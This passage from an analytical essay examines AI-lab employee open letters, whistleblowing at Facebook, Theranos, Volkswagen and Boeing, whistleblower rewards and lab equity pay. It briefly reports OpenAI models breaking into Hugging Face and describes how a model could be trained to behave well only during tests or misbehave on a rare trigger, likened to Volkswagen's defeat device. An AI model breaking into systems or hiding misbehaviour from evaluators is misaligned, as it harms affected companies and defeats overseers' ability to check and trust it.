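William Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguished trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets as knowledge that another organisation could use to copy a system. Confidential information is broader, and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give the company no competitive advantage. By these definitions, an engineer could reveal that managers had ignored a failed safety test, but not how her colleagues had built the model. The signatories also accepted that staff should try an anonymous reporting process before going public, once an adequate one existed.

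OpenAI had made its main concession on criticism before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after press reports about its exit contracts, it told former staff that it would not enforce their non-disparagement agreements or cancel their vested shares. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its safety policy that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's British contracts still included a lifetime ban on criticism when Liguori revealed hers in October 2026.

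All three companies have some way to report a concern anonymously. OpenAI announced a hotline in March 2024, Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy without giving their names, and Google runs a general compliance helpline. But these are internal channels, and the signatories wanted one that also reached regulators and independent experts.

It is harder to tell whether a company has a culture of open criticism. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. At Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon in 2026, and neither is known to have suffered for it. Google's lifetime clause discouraged the kind of criticism the signatories had in mind.

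No lab has publicly accepted the fourth commitment, which would require a company to promise in advance not to punish an employee for breaching confidentiality, even though the employee might be wrong that the other channels had failed. Lawmakers have since given some employees legal protection, which doesn't depend on their employer's consent.

### Support for Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 US officials gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its models on the Pentagon's terms. They threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use its models without its agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

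Employees of Google and OpenAI responded with a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together", according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They wanted both companies to keep refusing to allow domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight.

Google and OpenAI were both negotiating with the Pentagon, and the signatories believed that the government was trying to make each company give in for fear that the other would do so first. They argued that this tactic works only if neither company knows where the other stands, according to Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire*. The organisers checked that each signatory had a Google or OpenAI email address. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from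 Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) noted that signatories could withhold their names from the public.

The letter gained signatures quickly at Google, but its growth at OpenAI soon stalled. Fanpage's *L'IA non deve uccidere* counted 350 signatures from Google and 65 from OpenAI as the deadline arrived. A day later, Mr Branding reported 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI. By 2 March, Google had reached 691 but OpenAI only 96, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. Kim (2026) reported in South Korea's Dong-A Ilbo that the total stood at 957 on 4 March.

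Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk on Friday afternoon, MeriTalk reported. Within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's talks, OpenAI had its own agreement, "seemingly agreeing to terms Anthropic had rejected", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI employees who read the letter on Saturday were too late to help prevent the deal, which probably explains why so few signed after that.

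OpenAI said its agreement kept limits on surveillance and weapons. After public criticism, it also added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance to its policy, according to Kim. The staff may have contributed to that change, but they were only some of the critics. Clubic reported doubts that the limits would hold if the law changed.

Google signed in late April, after another staff petition. Both companies had now done what the signatories asked them not to do, and the signatories had never said how they would respond. Some employees of the two companies went further and, in a personal capacity, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

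### Pacing the Frontier

Employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They warned that the labs might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

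The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone complied, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter started with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The count was 1,224 the next day and 1,324 when Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded it on 2 August. The organisers had gathered most of the names before publication, so nobody had to sign alone in public.

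Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an estimate by the researcher Andrew Trask of how much of each workforce had signed:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because people can list an employer on LinkedIn without being on its payroll. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, its share was nearly 8%. The signatories were also unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the head of safety at Google DeepMind.

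Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying only that AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to control its pace. Google said only that it was "committed to developing AI safely and securely", according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

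The broad wording brought together people who disagreed. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who also signed wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, accused the signatories of "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. Zvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. So the 1,324 signatures are strong evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, but they don't show how many would use it now.

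### What governments and companies did by December 2026

The US government did not adopt the request but took some steps in that direction. It set up an incident hotline with China, and in September leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. President Trump still preferred voluntary to compulsory examinations of new models by intelligence agencies before release, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, went much further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

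Anthropic did more than the signatories had asked of any company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) used the letter's phrase and linked to its website, but gave two other reasons for slowing down: AI's growing part in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. The letter may have made it easier for Amodei to act on those reasons, since so many people at rival companies had already agreed publicly that the problem was real.

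In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also moved more than 100 employees to alignment and security and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

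These are real burdens, though Anthropic chose them and can drop them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi also thought the labs had not given outside evaluators the full access Amodei and Altman had promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI had published data on how its pretraining had improved over time and had suggested that labs could use such data to pace themselves. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November.

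### Why leaders can endorse a letter

Amodei could sign *Pacing the Frontier* because it called on the US government to act, not him, and any limits would also bind his competitors. A leader who wants to slow down but fears being overtaken has good reason to sign such a letter. So does a leader who has no intention of slowing down, because the signatories had conceded that no company could be expected to do so alone. His signature is therefore weak evidence of his intentions. The six-week delay is stronger evidence, because Anthropic had to give something up.

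Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Similarly, a venture firm reportedly helped to draft the petition that OpenAI's employees signed in 2023. OpenAI's involvement in the letter doesn't make the staff's worries insincere, but it means the letter put little pressure on their own leaders.

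Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a further suspicion, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Limits that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader best. But the rank-and-file signatories at Google and Meta had no lead to protect, because their companies were behind.

The letters also differed in how much the signatories risked:

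| Letter | Addressed to | Names | Main result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | The labs | 7 named, 6 anonymous | The labs met some of the requests in part |
| We Will Not Be Divided | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | Some named, some anonymous | Both companies signed with the Pentagon |
| Pacing the Frontier | The US government | Almost all named | Voluntary steps, but no international pacing system |

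Signatories hid their names when they were criticising their employer. *Pacing the Frontier* also carried a pseudonym, but not out of fear. The signatory, an OpenAI employee known online as roon, said he had signed with his real name and the organisers thought his pseudonym was "cooler". Anonymity protects signatories but makes a letter less persuasive, because outsiders can't tell whether an anonymous signatory runs a research team or joined last month.

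None of the three groups said what they would do if leaders refused their requests. OpenAI's staff did so in 2023, and the board gave way within two days, although Microsoft's job offers made their threat much easier to believe. The Google and OpenAI staff who supported Anthropic could have promised to stop working on military versions of the models. Such a promise would probably have attracted fewer signatures, but the leaders would have had to weigh it against the value of the contract.

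### What staff learn from a letter

A letter without a threat can still change what employees know about one another. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Once engineers who had worried privately see one another's names on a public list, those who would act only alongside a moderate number of others have less reason to wait.

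What employees can learn from an open letter about their colleagues depends on what the signatories risked. The 96 OpenAI employees who had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by 2 March had opposed a deal that their own leaders were negotiating or had just made. A colleague who wanted to refuse work on that deal could reasonably approach those who had signed by name. The 546 Anthropic signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* include that of Amodei, the chief executive. They are much less useful to someone planning to oppose him, because agreeing with him takes no courage.

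## Whistleblowers at Facebook, Theranos, Volkswagen and Boeing

The people who signed the three AI letters described their worries but published no internal evidence. Few whistleblowers at AI labs have published any, so the fuller record comes from other industries. At Facebook and Theranos, a few junior and mid-level employees gave outsiders evidence of what their leaders were hiding. At Volkswagen, dozens of people kept a fraud secret for up to nine years. At Boeing, employees raised concerns, but managers set them aside and the regulator mostly did not hear about them until two aircraft had crashed.

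### Facebook

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager on a team that tried to limit political misinformation. Facebook broke up the team after the US election of November 2020. She began copying research and discussions from the company's internal network, where staff could read the work of many other teams, and left in May 2021 with tens of thousands of documents. She said she had to take enough that "no one can question that this is real" (Snopes, 2021). The most damaging pages came from Instagram's own researchers. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that its critics had picked out the worst results and that most teenagers found Instagram helpful or neutral on most of the issues in the research.

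Haugen gave the documents to the Wall Street Journal, which started publishing them in September 2021. She also gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, where her lawyers filed at least eight complaints, according to CBS News. Fortune (2021) reported that the attorneys general of five states also received some of the documents, and that she spoke to French and British lawmakers. News organisations got versions without the names of users and junior staff.

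The SEC does not regulate children's safety, so Frances Haugen's lawyers argued that Facebook had misled investors about the harm its products did. According to Just Security, such misstatements could affect the company's valuation and so harm shareholders. Her lawyers filed two more complaints, about misinformation, in February 2022, Whistleblower Network News reported. The SEC is not known to have brought a case on any of the complaints.

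Other recipients of her disclosures did more. State attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram in November 2021, and more than 40 states sued Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, in October 2023. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, credits her disclosures with contributing to the European Union's Digital Services Act. She could have influenced only the later stages of that law, because the European Commission proposed it in December 2020, before she left Facebook.

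Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant, became a second witness. He had surveyed young Instagram users about unwanted sexual advances and other bad experiences, and emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the day Haugen testified to the Senate. Béjar says Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar testified in New Mexico's case against Meta, for which state investigators had also set up decoy accounts posing as children. In March 2026 the jury found that Meta had hidden what it knew about child exploitation and mental health, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026).

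The jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, though the state had asked for $2 billion (Los Angeles Times, *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million*, 2026). Meta's revenue in its latest quarter was about 160 times the penalty, and its shares rose after the verdict (The Week, *New Mexico jury finds Meta liable for child harm*). A day later a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. It was the first jury to treat such apps as defective products, according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts. Béjar testified again in August at a federal trial in Oakland (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026).

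Haugen fared well by the standards of whistleblowers. Facebook didn't sue her, she published a memoir and founded a nonprofit, and she could afford to leave because she had made money in cryptocurrency. But Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, had to stop promoting her critical 2025 memoir after Meta took her to arbitration.

Her leak also made the next one harder. In October 2021 Facebook closed some of its internal discussion groups on safety to most staff. In September 2025 several current and former researchers told Congress that Meta's lawyers began screening research on young people after Haugen's disclosures, and discouraged them from collecting evidence that children were harmed in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022. If the researchers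 are right, Meta responded to the leak partly by limiting the evidence that a later whistleblower could copy.

### Theranos

Theranos claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and in 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, both recent graduates, worked in its laboratories and saw the company's own device give different results for the same sample. They also saw Theranos use ordinary commercial machines for proficiency testing, in which a laboratory tests samples from an outside body that already knows their contents. A laboratory must test these samples the way it tests patients' blood, but Theranos used its own device for some patients.

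Shultz took this to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent back a scornful email. Shultz also told his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board, but his grandfather believed Holmes. In March 2014 Shultz wrote under a false name to New York's laboratory regulators, who replied that the practice he described looked like cheating. He and Cheung resigned that April, and Theranos kept testing patients.

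The Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou heard about Theranos in early 2015 from a pathologist who wrote a blog. He found the company's former laboratory director, and then Shultz and Cheung, and had his own blood tested at Theranos and elsewhere to compare the results. Theranos had lawyers pursue his sources. Two of the lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house. Shultz refused to sign the statements they wanted, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence.

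Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that licenses laboratories, in September 2015. Inspectors arrived within days, and Carreyrou's first article appeared in October. According to Dark Daily (2016), the agency called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was probably partly a routine inspection. In January 2016 the agency declared that the laboratory's practices "pose immediate jeopardy to patient safety", according to Fortune (2016).

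The inspectors confirmed much of what the two had seen. Theranos had kept running a blood test for six months despite erratic quality controls, affecting 81 patients (Groden, 2016, *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*). Its devices had often failed the company's own checks. The public learned that only later because Theranos had claimed parts of the inspection report were trade secrets, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

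The agency barred Holmes from running a laboratory for two years, and Theranos closed in 2018. In January 2022 a jury that had heard testimony from Cheung and others convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. She received a sentence of more than eleven years. As with Haugen's complaints, investor-protection law offered the most usable route, although neither Cheung nor Shultz had set out to protect investors.

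The two whistleblowers made a claim that someone else could test. Inspectors had the legal right and the training to check whether the laboratory got the same result twice from the same blood.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers knew about a fraud that was just as easy to test, but none of them is known to have told a regulator until 2015. The company described what happened in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice, pleading guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements.

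In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the US market. Their supervisors realised that it could not both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and attract enough buyers. So the engineers wrote software that detected the standard laboratory test, in which the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The car cleaned its exhaust properly during the test but much less on the road, where it sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit. American law calls such software a defeat device.

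In May 2006 one engineer warned colleagues that a similar function was pure test-cheating and must not go into the American cars. That autumn junior engineers, with their managers' support, took their objections to the head of engine development. He decided to go ahead and told the meeting, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 cars began breaking down because they stayed in test mode on ordinary roads. Engineers used a document to explain the cause to two senior managers, who both told them to destroy it. Engineers then improved the deception by having the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, which nobody does when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

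Outsiders found the discrepancy by testing the cars on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three vehicles, and two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen managers learned of the results in March 2014 and decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. California's air regulator repeated the tests and asked increasingly precise questions for more than a year, and US regulators eventually threatened not to approve the 2016 models.

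On 18 August 2015, managers approved a script for a meeting with the California officials the next day. There, one employee, whom the plea agreement doesn't name, ignored the script and explained that the cars treated their exhaust differently on the road than in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. Meanwhile, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check their files. Several took this as advice to delete them, and about 40 employees deleted thousands of files.

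Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and accepted an outside monitor for three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. It had also agreed to spend about $11 billion to compensate owners and repair environmental damage. According to the department, prosecutors charged some of those who had kept silent, including James Liang, an engineer who admitted helping to design the software. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

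People who help build something illegal have a reason to hide it, and that reason grows stronger the longer they stay silent. Volkswagen's engineers had also seen a senior manager respond to their objections by telling them to go ahead. Even the labour representatives, who held half the seats on the company's supervisory board, didn't expose the software.

### Boeing

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of an older airliner and wanted airlines to be able to fly it without expensive new pilot training. It added software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor on the outside of the plane. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

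Boeing had known about the danger for years, according to the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee, which published its investigation in September 2020. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could leave the plane vulnerable.

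The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. According to the committee, at least four of these employees knew about the simulator test and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also made MCAS about four times as powerful during development. Several FAA engineers said they had never learned of the change, so although they were competent to judge the system, they had an outdated description of it.

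Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018, four months before the first crash. He warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes, said he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing plane, and recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept it running, and Pierson retired that August. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and the board, and in December 2019 he testified to Congress. He has argued that factory defects contributed to the crashes. Boeing called the link unfounded, and the official investigations concentrated on MCAS, the sensor and the crews' responses rather than the production problems Pierson had warned about.

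Curtis Ewbank, an engineer, filed an internal complaint after the second crash, saying that managers had rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed partly because of its cost. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one person, one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him. Congress had meanwhile given the FAA more control over which company employees could act on the agency's behalf, and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

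John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's South Carolina plant, had complained that defective parts were going missing, and in 2017 the FAA established that the plant could not locate at least 53 of them. Barnett died by suicide in March 2024 while giving evidence in his claim that Boeing had retaliated against him. In January 2024 a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. FAA officials said they received 126 reports from whistleblowers about Boeing in the first months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Many of these whistleblowers probably had concerns earlier but waited to report them until they thought someone would listen.

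### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Famous cases can mislead, because employees whose reports to regulators go unanswered rarely make the news. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, took a wider sample, starting with 2,171 lawsuits that investors brought against companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept US companies with more than $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds, nearly all of which ended in settlements without an admission of guilt. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles and credited whoever first set off the exposure. By this rule, the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal exposed Enron, although the press usually credits Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive.

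In about 30% of cases the company itself brought the fraud to light, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. In the other 152:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees come first on this list, but 17% is a low share for the group that knows the most. Dyck and his colleagues thought that few, if any, frauds could happen without several employees knowing. More than a third of the employees who did speak hid their identities, and most of those who gave their names reported losing their jobs or their duties.

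The sample contains only frauds that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), by the same economists, estimates how many stay hidden. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. By comparing how much fraud then emerged at those companies and at others, the economists estimated that normally only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. If employees exposed 17% of 152 cases, or about 12% of all 216, they may have exposed about 4% of the frauds that took place. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies use different samples.

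Fraud examiners report a higher figure. In their 2026 survey of 2,402 cases, 43% came to light through a tip, according to Accounting Today, and employees supplied 55% of the tips, according to CFO Brew. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the cases. But these examiners mostly investigate staff who steal from their employers, and companies have good reason to welcome tips about that.

### Financial rewards

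Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so healthcare employees have a far better chance of such a reward. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds and 14% of frauds in other industries. They checked three other explanations for the difference. Frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare, employees in other regulated industries did not speak up unusually often, and the difference remained after they accounted for the number of management layers in each company. But the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, so the 41% represents fewer than ten whistleblowers.

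The same authors found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made employees more likely to come forward. Their data end in 2004, so the law had had very little time to work.

Later studies support rewarding whistleblowers. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that after appeals-court decisions made rewards more generous in some places, more people sued and a larger share of the suits ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra claims were not mostly worthless. Rewards also seem to deter fraud. Research by Lee, which Chicago Booth summarised, linked state reward laws to a 7% fall in the probability of accounting fraud, and found a similar effect for the SEC's programme. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd called the overall evidence "rather encouraging".

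Typical payments are much smaller than the famous ones. Dyck's successful whistleblowers collected $46.7 million on average, but Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, put the payment a whistleblower can expect under the same law at about $140,000. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when those exceed $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Its total awards fell from more than $255 million in fiscal year 2024 to just over $60 million in 2025, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC Office of the Whistleblower Awards Over $60 Million to Whistleblowers*. By August, the total for fiscal year 2026 was more than $88 million, according to Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026).

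An expected $140,000 would hardly tempt an AI researcher whose shares may be worth millions. These programmes also pay nothing when the company has broken no law, which is usually the case when an engineer thinks her employer is training a dangerous model. A very large reward could backfire. Zheng and Nan built a model in which a manager who discovers a defect decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it. When the reward is too large, the manager says nothing and the defect stays, according to Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*. The result is theoretical, but the account that Meta's researchers gave of its lawyers suggests that companies do react this way to the threat of disclosure.

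### A secret inside an AI lab

The four companies kept their secrets for very different lengths of time.

| Company | Insiders knew by | Public learned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | early 2014 | October 2015 | under 2 years |
| Facebook | 2019 | September 2021 | about 2 years |
| Boeing | 2012 | November 2018 | 6 years |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | September 2015 | 9 years |

The gaps were shorter where employees took evidence to outsiders. Four cases are too few to prove that this shortened them, and some Theranos employees had doubts well before 2014. But the reasons employees spoke up or kept quiet are directly relevant to what staff could do about a secret at an AI lab.

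Haugen could copy documents because Facebook let staff read one another's work. Lab leaders who wanted to hide a project would not put it on a company-wide network. Google limited knowledge of Dragonfly to a few hundred people for over a year, and a lab could use a much smaller team. The lab's engineers would also find it harder to show outsiders what they had found. Any reader can understand a survey of teenagers, but a change to a training process may be clear only to a few specialists, some of whom work for the same company.

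Outsiders could also buy a Volkswagen and drive it. They can test a released AI model in much the same way, but not one that a lab uses only internally. Testing a released model may not be enough either. Volkswagen's software lowered the cars' emissions when it recognised a test, and someone could train a model to behave well only during tests. The university's researchers detected the higher emissions by measuring the cars in ordinary use, but this approach is harder with a model that a lab has trained to misbehave only for one person or on one rare instruction.

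Measurable harm drew outside scrutiny to all four companies, including 346 deaths in Boeing's case. If an AI lab's leaders were planning to misuse their systems, the staff might be the only people who could object before any harm occurred. They would have to persuade a regulator or a journalist with a prediction, as Coxon did, without physical evidence such as a blood sample to compare.

Whistleblowers can find a legal route fairly easily, because companies make promises to investors about almost everything. Since Anthropic listed its shares, an engineer who knew that it had misdescribed a safety test in its filings could go to the SEC, as Haugen did. OpenAI staff have a similar option, because the law against deceiving investors also covers private companies, as the Theranos case showed. But the SEC's lawyers would have to judge whether the test mattered. The inspectors at Theranos's laboratory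 knew what a failed quality control meant, whereas no US agency routinely certifies AI models before release or has inspectors with comparable experience in AI.

Carreyrou's case against Theranos was strong partly because three former employees from its laboratories described the same faults. A secret project at an AI lab might also have several witnesses. Volkswagen had dozens, but their number did not help, because most had taken part in the fraud and risked prosecution by speaking. Guilt can also make people talk, especially when they expect someone else to talk first. In Dyck's sample, a wish to avoid legal liability seems to have motivated about 35% of the employees who gave their names. At Volkswagen, that pressure came only when regulators threatened to block the next year's cars. Someone who could withhold what an AI lab needs, such as chips or permission to release a model, could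 put its staff in the same position by asking questions so precise that they would have to either lie or tell the truth.

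## Equity, confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

Employees of an AI lab may keep quiet even when a regulator or journalist would listen, because speaking could cost them more than they would otherwise earn in a lifetime. Labs pay their staff largely in equity, meaning shares or rights to their value. They also ask staff to sign non-disclosure agreements, which forbid revealing confidential information, and sometimes non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticising the company even with public information. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to cancel the equity of people who left without promising never to criticise it.

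### How equity pay works

A new employee usually receives stock options or stock awards. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option, so it becomes more valuable as the company grows. A stock award is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. Both vest, meaning the employee earns them gradually.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million options in 2024. A quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the following three years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At the end of 2025 he had 8.2 million unvested options. If he had left then, he would have given up about $667 million, based on Anthropic's listing price eleven months later.

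An employee who leaves before the first vesting date gets no equity. When Coxon worked at Anthropic, employees waited six months for their first shares to vest. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI told staff in December 2025 it was abolishing its own six-month wait, so that new hires could take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. The change also means that a new hire has less to lose by objecting to something.

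Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually need the company's consent, so most wait for a tender offer, in which the company decides who may sell and how much. Someone who left years ago may therefore still need the company's goodwill. OpenAI used to let former employees sell at most $2 million of equity in a tender offer, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. It promised equal treatment in June 2024, after CNBC reported the difference.

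### What staff own and when they can sell it

OpenAI and Anthropic have let staff sell much larger amounts of stock since the 2023 OpenAI sale that Altman's dismissal nearly stopped. Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) gives the size of OpenAI's last three sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports that more than 600 people sold shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. Anthropic started with a small buyback in 2025, described in The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It lined up $5 billion to $6 billion from investors for its next sale, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026)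 gives the final amount.

| Sale | Total sold | Company valuation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | Two years' service; up to 20% of a person's shares, at most $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Shares held for two years; at most $30 million each |
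| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4.66 billion | about $350 billion | One year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI itself bought the shares |

Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares in April 2026 than investors were willing to buy, perhaps because they expected the price to rise. Those who did sell received $25.91 a share, less than a third of the $83 at which Anthropic listed in November. Employees who keep their shares in the hope of a higher price also have more to lose if they fall out with the company.

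At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's employees had $119 billion in paper gains on their options, about $73 billion of it on vested options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company had also promised them 1.03 billion shares as stock awards, worth about $85 billion at the listing price. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) reports that staff had not yet met the service condition for these awards on the day of the listing. Someone who resigned that day would have kept her vested options but lost her unvested options and stock awards.

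NDTV Profit's average of nearly $44 million per employee is misleading because the earliest staff own much more than recent hires. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 of the 5,300 employees held more than $1 million after the listing. About 600 of them held more than $100 million, and another 2,800 held more than $10 million, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. Hill used public information because Anthropic doesn't disclose individual holdings.

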